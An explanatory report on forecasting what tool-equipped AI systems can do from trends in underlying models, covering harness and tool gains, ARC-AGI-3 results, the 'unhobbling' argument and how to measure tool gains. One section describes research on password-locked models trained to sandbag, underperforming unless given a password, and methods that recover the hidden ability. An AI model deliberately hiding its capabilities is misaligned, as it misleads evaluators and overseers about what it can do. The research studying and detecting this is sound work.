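# Forecasting what AI systems with tools can do from trends in the underlying models

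## The forecasting problem and its terms

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence will be able to do usually start from trained models. Testers score each model, and a forecaster plots the scores of successive models and extends the line. But people rarely use a model by itself. A chatbot that searches the web, or a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests, combines a model with other software, and the combination often does far more than the model could alone. The forecaster has to use the trend in models to predict what these larger systems will be able to do.

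A model's score can depend on the setup it runs in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 model, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup and 70.3% in another, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), an account of the annual results from the foundation that runs the test. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists the 100% score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games on a two-dimensional board. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and people can solve all of the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs compared with a typical human.

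The same model produced both scores, with different software around it. A language model keeps no memory of its own between requests, so the request for move 50 must include everything the model needs for that move. ARC Prize's Standard setup carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other setup, the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's own features to preserve the model's reasoning from earlier moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to condense the conversation when it grows long.

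ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives fuller figures for the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
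| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

How much the Provider Adapter adds depends on the effort level. It added about 36 points at the highest effort and about 80 at low effort, because effort greatly affected scores in the Standard setup but hardly affected them with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort level, so higher spending doesn't explain their higher scores.

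The right score depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard setup to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The choice can change the models' ranking. Faisal reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard setup with 81.2%, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's table of best scores, Claude Fable 5.2 comes fourth with 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2, GPT-6 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

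### Model, tool and harness

The *underlying model* is the trained model without any tools. In the systems this report covers, it is a language model, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can write a search query or a command that deletes a file, but it cannot run either.

A *tool* is a program or service that the model can call, such as a command line, a search engine, a calculator or another AI model. The *harness* is the program that connects the model to its tools, runs it in a loop and manages its memory. Many writers call this a "scaffold", and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as near-synonyms. It also warns against confusing the harness with an "evaluation harness", which is a program that runs a whole system through a set of test tasks and records the results.

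ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, in which the model could write and run code. In one maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for the patrols. One pass through the loop in this kind of setup goes roughly as follows.

1. The harness puts together a text: the task, a description of the available tools and how to call them, the history so far and the current state of the board. It sends this text to the model.
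2. The model writes a reply. Part of the reply follows an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its input, for instance a short Python program that looks for a path through the maze.
3. The harness finds the call in the reply, checks that the rules allow it and hands the program to a Python interpreter. The model does nothing in the meantime.
4. The interpreter runs the program and prints a result, which may be a list of moves or an error message. The harness adds that output to the history as text.
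5. The harness sends the longer history back to the model, which writes another call or commits to a move.

The loop repeats until the model stops calling tools or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Much of the loop's benefit comes from the fourth step, because an error message gives the model something to correct. A model that answers once and stops gets no such feedback. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an *agent* by this closed loop and excludes any fixed script that does not revise its behaviour as its observations change.

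The model in a system with tools need not be large. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-competition prize for ARC-AGI-3 to a small open-source model that plays by writing and running Python, treating each game as an interactive coding problem. It is unclear whether such a result should be credited to the model. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

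Harnesses vary widely in size. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven that programmers use. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python around a single command-line tool, while Anthropic's Claude Code gives the model 43 separate tools. On a standard test of software repair, mini-SWE-agent's published scores fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. These scores show that a simple loop can score well, but they come from different models at different dates, so they can't show that the extra code is worthless.

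Barbaste and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both define the harness as everything except the model, so it includes the tools. That definition makes sense for engineers, but a forecaster does better to separate tools from the rest of the harness, because a new search engine and a better way of handling memory have different causes. The *tool gain* is the change in a model's score when someone adds tools and holds all else fixed. The *harness gain* is the change when someone swaps one harness for another. By these definitions, the 29.7-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is a harness gain, and the tool gain in that comparison is zero because neither setup let the model run code.

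A *tool-equipped system* is the model plus its harness, its tools and its budget of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), time or money. The definition includes the budget because a system that can run for a day can try things that a system limited to ten minutes can't.

*Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance, and a low score can result from too little of it. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the score tripled when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old context. ARC Prize answered that it uses a standardised setup, without any provider's special settings, so that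 comparisons are fair. Both positions are reasonable, but the official score understated what the model could do in July by a factor of at least three.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Many sources call the underlying model the "base model". Guo and colleagues, for example, describe an experiment that improved the harness "under a fixed base model", meaning the finished model inside the system. In the older and narrower sense, a base model is the result of the first large training run, before any further training to follow instructions or to act. *Pretrained model* is the clearer name for that. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "Base LLMs" in a third sense, for general-purpose language models that answer in one go, without extended reasoning.

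The size of a gain depends on which model is the baseline. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) starts from the pretrained model. Its list of "post-training enhancements" includes giving a model a web browser, training it to use the browser, and training it to follow instructions. Someone who starts from the finished model counts all of that training as part of the baseline and only the browser as the gain. The gain over the pretrained model may be much larger than the gain over the finished one, so the two figures don't belong on the same chart.

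### Why a trend in models is not enough

Davidson and colleagues observed in a 2023 survey that forecasting research had concentrated on the first training run. Researchers had measured growth in computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency, and how larger runs raised test scores. They had paid little attention to what people add to a model afterwards, although most of the additions in the survey raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The increase in training compute needed to match an addition's benefit is called its compute-equivalent gain.

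Testers now publish far more about whole systems, but they still tend to list scores by model name. ARC Prize's results table has columns for the date, provider, model and scores, but none for the harness. A forecaster who plots its ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI will see a jump from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached only 62.7%. By subtraction, about 37 of the 92 points gained came from the change of harness, though this split is too simple if a better harness helps a better model more.

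People usually want to forecast the system rather than the model alone. An employer deciding what to automate is interested in the assistant that can open files and send messages, and so is a security team trying to guess what an attacker will have next year. Davidson and colleagues gave the example of a model that researchers had connected to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. They also noted that the extra training for such additions typically cost less than 1% of the original training run. Many people can therefore extend a model that only a few companies could have trained, so forecasting the system partly means forecasting what those people will build.

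Harnesses also change between model releases. OpenAI's change of settings in July raised the score of a model that was already out. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and again in July 2026, and the changes forced them to revise three of their earlier general findings. Forecasting is harder when the model and harness change on the same day, as they sometimes do. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, that users would complete computer tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, thanks to the new model and an update to Codex, its coding harness. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from each.

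### Three possibilities for the gain

If *m* is the score that a forecaster expects of the underlying model at some future date, and *g* is the tool gain at that date, then the expected score of the tool-equipped system is *m* + *g*. Forecasters can estimate *m* from trends in models. Estimating *g* is harder because, although anyone can measure today's tool gain, it may change by then.

The gain from tools may be a one-time boost that raises the whole trend line by a fixed amount without changing its slope. A calculator might have this effect by eliminating a certain class of arithmetic mistakes.

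The gain from tools and other enhancements may grow with the model. Davidson and colleagues noted that many enhancements only begin to work once a model is large enough, and that prompting a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more. A stronger model may likewise write better search queries and detect sooner that a program has returned nonsense. They wrote that it was an open question how the gains change as training grows.

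The gain from the harness may instead shrink as models learn to do more of its work. Guo and colleagues describe developers training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which the harness used to handle. They do not expect the harness to disappear. Training could also increase or reduce the gain from tools. A model that has learned to do reliable arithmetic needs its calculator less, whereas a model that has learned to search well gets more out of a search engine.

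The same trend in models can lead to different forecasts for systems with tools, depending on how *g* changes. Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 60% with tools, so *g* is 20 points, and its successor will score 55% alone. If tools give a one-time boost, *g* stays at 20 points and the successor scores 75% with tools. If *g* grows to 30 points, the successor scores 85%. If *g* shrinks to 5 points, the successor scores 60%, and users of the version with tools see no progress even though the underlying model improved by 15 points.

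We can't use the ARC-AGI-3 results to decide among these. The gap between the best scores in the two setups was 37.2 points for GPT-6 Astra and 29.7 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller gap may not mean the gain is fading, because the newer model's higher score was 100%, and the scale left no room for a larger gain. The gap also comes from how the setups handle memory, not from tools. The answer may well vary from one tool to another.

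The work of making such a forecast falls into these steps:

1. Decide whether a tool unlocks ability that the model already has (what the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling") or supplies something new.
2. Measure the tool gain, and test whether it holds as models improve.
3. Build the forecast, either by adding the gain to a trend in underlying models or by extending a trend in tool-equipped systems directly, for example in the length of task they can complete.
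4. Compare earlier forecasts made in these ways with what happened.
5. Allow for the tools that will exist by the forecast date, and for improvements that people make to a model after its release.
6. Treat separately the systems whose tools are AI models, since those tools improve as well.
7. Where the forecast concerns danger, set the level of ability at which stronger protections begin, with a margin for error and for later gains.

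## Whether a tool unlocks ability or supplies it

### The unhobbling argument

A model that can't run a program may still know how to write one. If so, a command line lets it use a skill it already has. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) built this idea into a forecast of AI progress through 2027.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that training gives models a great deal of raw ability, but that simple limits keep them from using it. He called such models "hobbled" and the removal of the limits "unhobbling". In his opening example, mathematics, people had until a few years earlier made language models answer hard problems without working through them first, which most humans couldn't do either. Prompting a model to write out the steps ("chain of thought") removed that limit.

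He listed six kinds of change.

| Change | Aschenbrenner's evidence |
|---|---|
| Training on human ratings of answers | Raters liked a small model with this training as much as one over 100 times larger without it |
| Chain of thought | Worth more than a tenfold increase in compute on maths and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding | GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real software tasks, and 14–23% inside the harness of an agent called Devin |
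| Tools | ChatGPT could browse the web and run some code |
| Longer context | A small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant text can beat a much larger one with 4,000 |
| Better training after the first run | GPT-4 rose from about 50% to 72% on competition maths after its release |

Tools are the only entry where he gave no separate estimate of the benefit. He relied instead on the survey by Davidson and colleagues. In his summary, it found that techniques such as scaffolding and tool use typically give gains equivalent to multiplying compute by 5 to 30. He also cited a result from METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which performance on one set of tasks rose from 5% to nearly 40% with the same pretrained GPT-4.

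Aschenbrenner counted orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that each was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they had risen by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027. He treated unhobbling as an additional gain but gave no forecast number for it. He wrote that it was hard to put on the same scale and guessed that its gains were roughly similar in size.

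From this he inferred that chatbots would turn into agents. Unhobbling had already turned raw pretrained models into chatbots, and by 2027 he expected something like a remote worker whom a company could hire. Such an agent would need enough context to learn a job as a new employee does, and it would have to be able to use a computer and think for millions of tokens instead of hundreds. He roughly estimated the value of the extra thinking from the board game Hex, where 1.2 orders of magnitude more computing during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models behaved similarly, four more orders of magnitude of thinking would be worth about three of training, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought the agent might need a model only somewhat better than GPT-4.

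### Elicited and supplied gains

The word "unhobbling" covers both unlocking abilities a model already has and supplying ones it lacks. In one passage Aschenbrenner listed "unlocking latent capabilities and giving them tools" as if these were separate, and in another he wrote that tools unlock latent capabilities. He compared a model without tools to a person without a calculator, but a calculator does the arithmetic whether or not its owner could have done it.

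An *elicited gain* is an improvement from skill the model already had but couldn't use, as when a model that can program gets a command line. A *supplied gain* is an improvement from work the tool does, as when a solver searches millions of combinations or a database provides this morning's prices.

Whether a tool unlocks an ability or supplies it depends on what it means for a model to have a skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it performs the task well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself provide the capability. To test translation from French, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Aschenbrenner counted it as unhobbling when Gemini 1.5 Pro used a dictionary and a grammar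 in its context to learn to translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers. By this definition, the example is only partly unhobbling, because the model could already learn a language from books but the books supplied the vocabulary.

Most tools likewise unlock some ability and supply some. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, proved that a tool can give a model solutions it can't practically reach through text alone. Their proof uses a problem whose answer is a string of *m* random bits stored in a black box. A model with access to the box can look the answer up, while one without access has to guess and succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The tool supplies almost all of this gain, since the model contributes only the query.

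Their argument about length applies more closely to ordinary tool use. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, whereas checking them one by one in prose would take far more text than fits in a model's context. The model may have learned the method, but it needs the interpreter to carry it out. The gain depends on both what the model has learned and the tool's computation, and either alone would achieve little.

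Lin and Xu also looked at how a model used Python on competition maths. Sometimes it used Python only for tedious calculations, which is the closest case to a tool purely supplying ability. On other problems, it reduced a geometry question to an equation and then wrote a program to search for solutions. It also tested guesses with small programs and changed its approach in response to the results. These last two uses depended on the model's judgement about what to use a program for.

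They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python, and compared it with the same model without Python on 512 hard problems, allowing 256 tries at each. 15.4% of the problems were solved only with Python, and 1.8% only without it. Python's advantage was about 9 percentage points even on the problems least suited to computation, so the interpreter helped with more than calculation.

The comparison is flawed because the version with Python also had extra training. Lin and Xu cite a theorem that this kind of training, on text alone, can only change the odds of solutions the model could already produce. But even within that limit, training could raise the odds of a correct solution from one in ten thousand to one in ten, and the problem would then count as newly solved. Some of the 15.4% may therefore come from the training rather than from Python.

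A model's final score doesn't show how much the tool contributed. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) compares two models that both scored 99.2% on a 2025 mathematics competition with code available. One called the tool on 99.7% of problems and the other on 66.4%.

### Four tests

Four tests help to separate elicited from supplied gains, and an example with invented numbers shows how they work together. Suppose a system has to draw up hospital rotas. Each of 100 tasks describes the staff, shifts and rules in prose, and a rota passes only if it breaks no rule. The tool is a constraint solver, a program that takes formal rules and searches for an arrangement that satisfies them all. The model alone solves 30 tasks. With the solver, it solves the same 30 plus 50 others, so the tool gain is 50 percentage points.

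If the tool scores as well without the model as with it, the tool is supplying the ability. A score of zero without the model is only weak evidence that the tool supplies nothing, because a command line also scores zero when nobody is typing. Running the tool with a human expert in the model's place helps show what the tool contributes. In the rota example, the solver solves no tasks by itself because it can't read prose. When an expert translates the rules into formal constraints, it solves 97 tasks, which shows that it can do nearly all of the searching.

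If a weaker model catches up with a stronger one when given the same tool, the tool supplies most of the ability. If the weaker model gains little, the stronger model's gain depends on ability the weaker one lacks. Suppose a weaker model goes from 10 rotas to 35 with the solver, gaining half as much as the stronger model because it mistranslates more of the rules.

Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The tools seem to have supplied this gain, since a model that can look up a fact doesn't need to have learned it. But Davidson and colleagues also cite Toolformer as an enhancement that works only once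 a model is large enough, so the model still needed some skill to use the tools.

*ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) tested the same harness on small and leading models. The models rewrote mathematical proofs to make them shorter or better organised, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The harness gave each model the relevant definitions, the state of the proof after every step and a summary in plain language. Both small and leading models improved. This suggests that the extra information was useful in itself, but working out how much of the gain was elicited and how much was supplied would also require comparing its size across models.

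One test is to train the model briefly without the tool. A few worked examples can't teach it much that is new, so if they raise its unaided score close to its score with the tool, the model already had the skill and wasn't using it. In the rota example, 20 worked solutions raise the unaided score from 30 to 42, and another 200 raise it only to 44. If the 12 new successes from the first 20 solutions are among the 50 that the solver added, then about 12 points of the tool gain didn't need a solver.

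Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a way to measure how much a model takes in from such training. The quantity is

EDL = Σ (ℓ<sub>i</sub> − L)

where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's error on example *i* just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples, both in bits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the errors on five examples are 9, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the finished model's average error is 1 bit. The model has then absorbed 8 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 11 bits. A large and lasting improvement from so little information points to a skill that was already there, while a new skill normally takes more. Testers should be careful with the first few examples, however, because a model may simply be learning the format of the answers.

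A model can fail this test because it lacks skill or because it lacks access to something the task requires. Without a command line, even a model that programs very well can't edit a file, however much it practices, and training can't give it this morning's prices. So the tester also has to look at why the model failed.

A reviewer can read the failed attempts and separate those where the model had the right plan but no means to carry it out (lack of access) from those where the plan was wrong (lack of judgement). If a tool fixes failures of access, the plan was the model's, though the tool may still have done much of the work of carrying it out. If it fixes failures of judgement, it either supplied something the model lacked or gave feedback that let the model correct itself.

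In the rota example, the model fails 70 tasks without the solver. In 55 it states every rule correctly but loses track during the search, and in 15 it misreads a rule. The solver fixes 48 of the 55. It also fixes 2 of the 15, because it reports that no rota is possible and the model then goes back and finds its mistake. Of the 20 remaining failures, 13 come from misread rules, 4 from syntax errors in the constraints, and 3 from the solver running out of time.

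Taken together, the tests indicate that about 12 of the 50 points come from ability the model already had. Most of the other 38 come from the solver's search, but the system gets them only when the model has read the rules correctly.

### Experiments that hide an ability

The training test works only if brief training can bring out a hidden ability. Researchers have checked this by hiding an ability on purpose, so they know it is there, and then trying to recover it.

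Greenblatt and colleagues did this with *password-locked models*. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they made a 7-billion-parameter model imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password on programming, maths, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code and a small artificial task.

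On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked performance in others, even when the subjects had different passwords. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model left the score well below the locked model's true score. When the researchers could only mark answers right or wrong, training worked much less well if the locked model hardly ever produced a right answer to reward.

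Later work recovered hidden ability without retraining. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. They found a direction along which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to the value it had in honest answers. Across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked scores, about as much as further training did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. On three locked models built by other researchers, the method closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap.

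It failed on "circuit-broken" models, which are trained to divert their internal activity each time they run. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) covers both kinds of locked model and intervenes on attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. The paper still treats training on a few correct demonstrations as a strong baseline.

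These results show that a model can have much more ability than its ordinary score indicates, and that very little information may bring that ability out. They don't show how often this happens naturally. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. The experiments also involve no tools, and Greenblatt and colleagues state that recovering ability through training doesn't help to estimate what tools add. So the evidence supports Aschenbrenner's premise about hidden ability much better than his treatment of tools.

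### Objections and replies

If a model fails a task and a system built on it later succeeds, proponents of the unhobbling argument can say the model had the ability all along, and then no result would count against the argument. The definition from Greenblatt and colleagues partly addresses this by ruling out help that contains the answer, and the measure from Donoway and colleagues adds a number. Neither helps a forecaster much in advance. It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might work, and Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training. I think the sensible rule is to count an ability as latent once someone has elicited it, and to treat any other claim of latent ability as a guess.

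Developers can also remove a given limit only once. OpenAI's change of settings in July 2026 tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score, but the same change can't triple it again. A forecast that extrapolates from past unhobbling gains therefore assumes a steady supply of new limits to remove. Aschenbrenner conceded that unhobblings are "likely finite". The best reply is that better models run into limits that didn't matter before. For example, a model that can work for only five minutes loses nothing by having no memory of last week. Aschenbrenner's 2024 list of remaining limits included the inability to use a computer and the habit of answering without thinking first. Developers have since removed both, which supports his forecast for those years but leaves fewer of the listed limits to remove.

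Another objection is that the model gets credit for the tool's work under this argument. If a search engine finds the answer, the success is weak evidence of what the model knew. One can reply that knowing what to search for is a skill, and that an employer who wants rotas doesn't care which component produced them. That reply is good enough for describing today's system, but it fails when someone uses today's gain to predict the next one, because models and tools improve for different reasons and at different speeds.

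The step from chatbot to agent raises the same difficulty within the model itself. Aschenbrenner wrote that models already had most of the raw ability for long projects and needed only a few extra skills, but he added in a note that acquiring those skills would require a new kind of training. If that training has to put a lot of new information into the model, it is teaching, and "unhobbling" is the wrong word for it. The agents may still arrive on his schedule, but a forecaster would have to predict the progress of the training and couldn't assume that GPT-4 already had the ability.

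### Why the answer changes the forecast

A tool that only elicits ability can't raise a model's score beyond what the model's own ability allows. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scores 60% without a tool and would score 75% if it used everything it knows. No tool can elicit more than 15 points from it. Developers may also train the next model to use that ability unaided, so that its score without the tool already includes those 15 points. A forecaster who then adds the old tool gain to the new model's score counts the same points twice.

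When a tool supplies an ability, the resulting gain depends on how the tool itself changes. A faster solver can raise the scores of every model that can call it, including models released years earlier, while a database that nobody updates becomes less useful however good the models become. Forecasting these gains requires a trend for the tool as well as one for the model.

When a task needs both the model and the tool, their success rates multiply. In the rota example, the model translates the rules correctly in 83 tasks out of 100, and the solver finishes about 97% of correctly translated tasks, so the system should solve about 0.83 × 0.97, or 80%. If the next model translates 95% correctly, the system reaches about 92% with the same solver, whereas a perfect solver with the current model would bring it to only 83%. Most of the remaining improvement therefore has to come from the model,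 even though the solver supplied most of the original gain.

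## Measuring how much tools add

The hospital-rota example assumed scores of 30 tasks without the solver and 80 with it. In practice, someone has to measure both scores, and small differences between the two sets of runs can create a false gain or hide a real one. A forecaster then needs to express the result in a unit that allows comparison with the progress of the underlying models.

### Running the comparison

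To measure how much tools add, testers run the same tasks with and without them. Experimenters call these two conditions "arms".

1. Pick one exact version of the model and use it in both arms.
2. Fix the tasks and the grader before the first run, and count every task in both arms, including any that crash.
3. Give both arms the same reasoning setting and the same limit on tokens, and record what each arm actually spends.
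4. Keep the harness and the instructions the same, apart from the descriptions of the tools.
5. Run every task several times in each arm.
6. Compare the arms task by task and put an interval around the difference.
7. Read the transcripts of failed runs for technical faults. Fix any fault and run both arms again.

A model's name doesn't always identify its version. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and the other in October 2024. A tester who used the older one without tools and the newer one with tools would mistakenly count four months of training progress as a gain from tools. Subtracting one published score from another is even riskier, because other settings usually differ too. Published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, include both 33% and 62%.

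Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, measured the effect of some of the other settings. Nine small open models read reports of software problems and had to name the functions that needed changing. In both arms they could list files, read them and search for exact text, and in one arm they could also search by meaning and use a map of how the parts of the code connect. Bellam wrote down the hypotheses and statistical tests before the runs, used 500 tasks and ran each condition five times. The four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B named all the right functions in 11.4% of runs without the extra tools and 21.4% with them.

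That gain of about 10 points fell to 5 when Bellam turned on the model's reasoning mode in both arms. The gain also depended on the harness. The larger Qwen3-32B gained 2.6 points in the main harness and 10.2 in one that offered a plain command line, where the model found the right code on its own less than half as often. A test that keeps the reasoning mode and harness the same in both arms therefore measures the gain only for that combination. If they differ between arms, the result also includes the effect of the extra reasoning or the better harness.

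*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably nine benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of complete systems scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the underlying models scored only 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the scores for model rankings by at most 0.10, because much of the uncertainty came from testing so few harnesses. Testers who want to make a claim about the model may therefore learn more by adding a second harness than by adding another thousand tasks.

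Tools also tend to make a model work longer, and longer work can raise a score by itself. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) examines H-EPM, a memory system that suggests which tools to call. Random suggestions worked about as well as the real ones. Without any memory system, a plain instruction not to give up before trying the available tools beat H-EPM on two of three models. The gain seems to have come from making more calls. Too tight a limit on how long a model can work hides gains. Gemma 4 12B, one of Bellam's models, ended 55% of its runs without submitting an answer, whichever tools it had, so its near-zero gain is weak evidence about the tools.

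A placebo can separate the effect of what a tool returns from the effect of simply having the tool. Bellam built a version of the extra tools with the same names and output format that returned random pieces of the same code. Most of the models scored about the same with the placebo as with no extra tools, so the real tools helped because of the information they returned. Two small models did worse with the placebo. In *Beyond Direct Gains*, He, Dai and colleagues propose similar controls for hints in mathematics problems: no hint, an empty hint in the right format, a helpful hint, a misleading hint and a hint with a false fact.

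### Graders, noise and faults

A tool may raise a model's score just by helping it format its answers. Qwen3-4B gave at least one answer in a valid format in 44% of runs without the extra tools and in 83% with them, because the tools printed function names that it could copy. Among runs with a valid answer, the gains for most of the Qwen3 models shrank to 2 or 3 points, but that comparison is distorted because the tools affect which runs qualify. Bellam also scored only whether the model named the right files, which is a better check because formatting can't inflate it. All nine models gained on that measure.

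A harness can also do so much of a task that the benchmark scores can't be used to compare models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-extraction test on which two leading models both scored 97.5 and a script containing no model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, turned the pages and removed duplicates. The grader checked the form of the submission and gave an invented set of records the same score as the correct set. When the models had to decide how to handle those steps themselves and were graded against the true records, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Running the harness without a model is an easy check that most published comparisons could usefully include.

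Random variation between runs is another source of error. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, reports that one model solved 38, 36 and 38 of 72 problems in three identical runs. With only a single run, a tool that helped the model solve two more problems would be impossible to tell from chance. In Bellam's data, variation between repeated runs made up 38% to 89% of the variance in the per-task difference between arms.

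Comparing task by task narrows the interval, because hard tasks are hard in both arms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without tools and 60 with them. Of these, 32 are the same tasks, 28 succeed only with tools and 8 only without. If *b* tasks succeed only with tools and *c* only without, out of *n*, then

gain = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*

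The gain is 20 points with a standard error of 5.7, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 31 points. Treating the arms as two unrelated samples would widen it to 6 to 34.

The 8 lost tasks should be examined along with the 28 new successes. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) sorts changes like these into four groups, by whether the task was gained or lost and whether the model called the tool. If the model never called the tool on 10 of the 28 new successes, something else explains those 10, perhaps a longer prompt or chance. A model can also call a tool often and gain little from it. *AutoformBench* gave two models a textbook, which they consulted in more than 93% of runs. One solved 204 of 341 tasks with the book and 200 without it, and the other solved 136 with it and 133 without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found the same pattern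 in models that work with images, where many tool calls only confirmed an answer or helped on a problem the model could solve without them.

When a system has several tools, a tester can add or remove them one at a time, but each tool's measured effect depends on which others are present. *TopoBench* (2026) did this on 50 hard puzzles about joining islands with bridges. The model solved 40% without tools. With tools only for making moves and drawing the board, it solved 26%, because the extra exchanges filled its context and led to repeated backtracking. Adding a tool that summarised the state of the puzzle in numbers raised the score to 42%, and adding three more raised it to 50%. The first two tools therefore appear harmful and the summary tool appears to add 16 points, but adding them in another order could give different figures. With the full set, the model solved five more puzzles than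 without tools. Treating the two conditions as separate samples gives a 95% interval of roughly −9 to +29 points for that gain.

Technical faults bias the measured tool gain in a predictable direction. If a search engine rejects every query, the gain looks too small. It looks too large if the prompt for the run without tools still tells the model to call one, because the model then fails for a reason unrelated to ability. *AgentHop* (2026), which asks multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, allows for such failures by comparing tool gains only among models that give valid answers without tools. Automatic fault detection helps but can itself fail, so somebody has to read at least a sample of the transcripts. Bellam's count of runs that overflowed the model's context was zero because the detector looked for the wrong error message, and the corrected count was 1,192.

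### Choosing a unit

| Unit | Meaning | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Score with tools minus score without | Compresses gains near 0% and 100% |
| Odds ratio | Odds of success with tools divided by odds without | Unstable when either score is very close to 0% or 100% |
| Months of progress | Time the models alone take to improve as much | Needs a trend on the same tasks without tools |
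| Time horizon | Change in the length of task the system completes | Needs tasks that skilled people have timed |
| Capability index | Change in a score that combines many benchmarks | Needs results on many benchmarks |
| Cost at equal accuracy | How much cheaper the same score becomes | Depends on current prices |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute that would help as much | Needs comparable models of several sizes |

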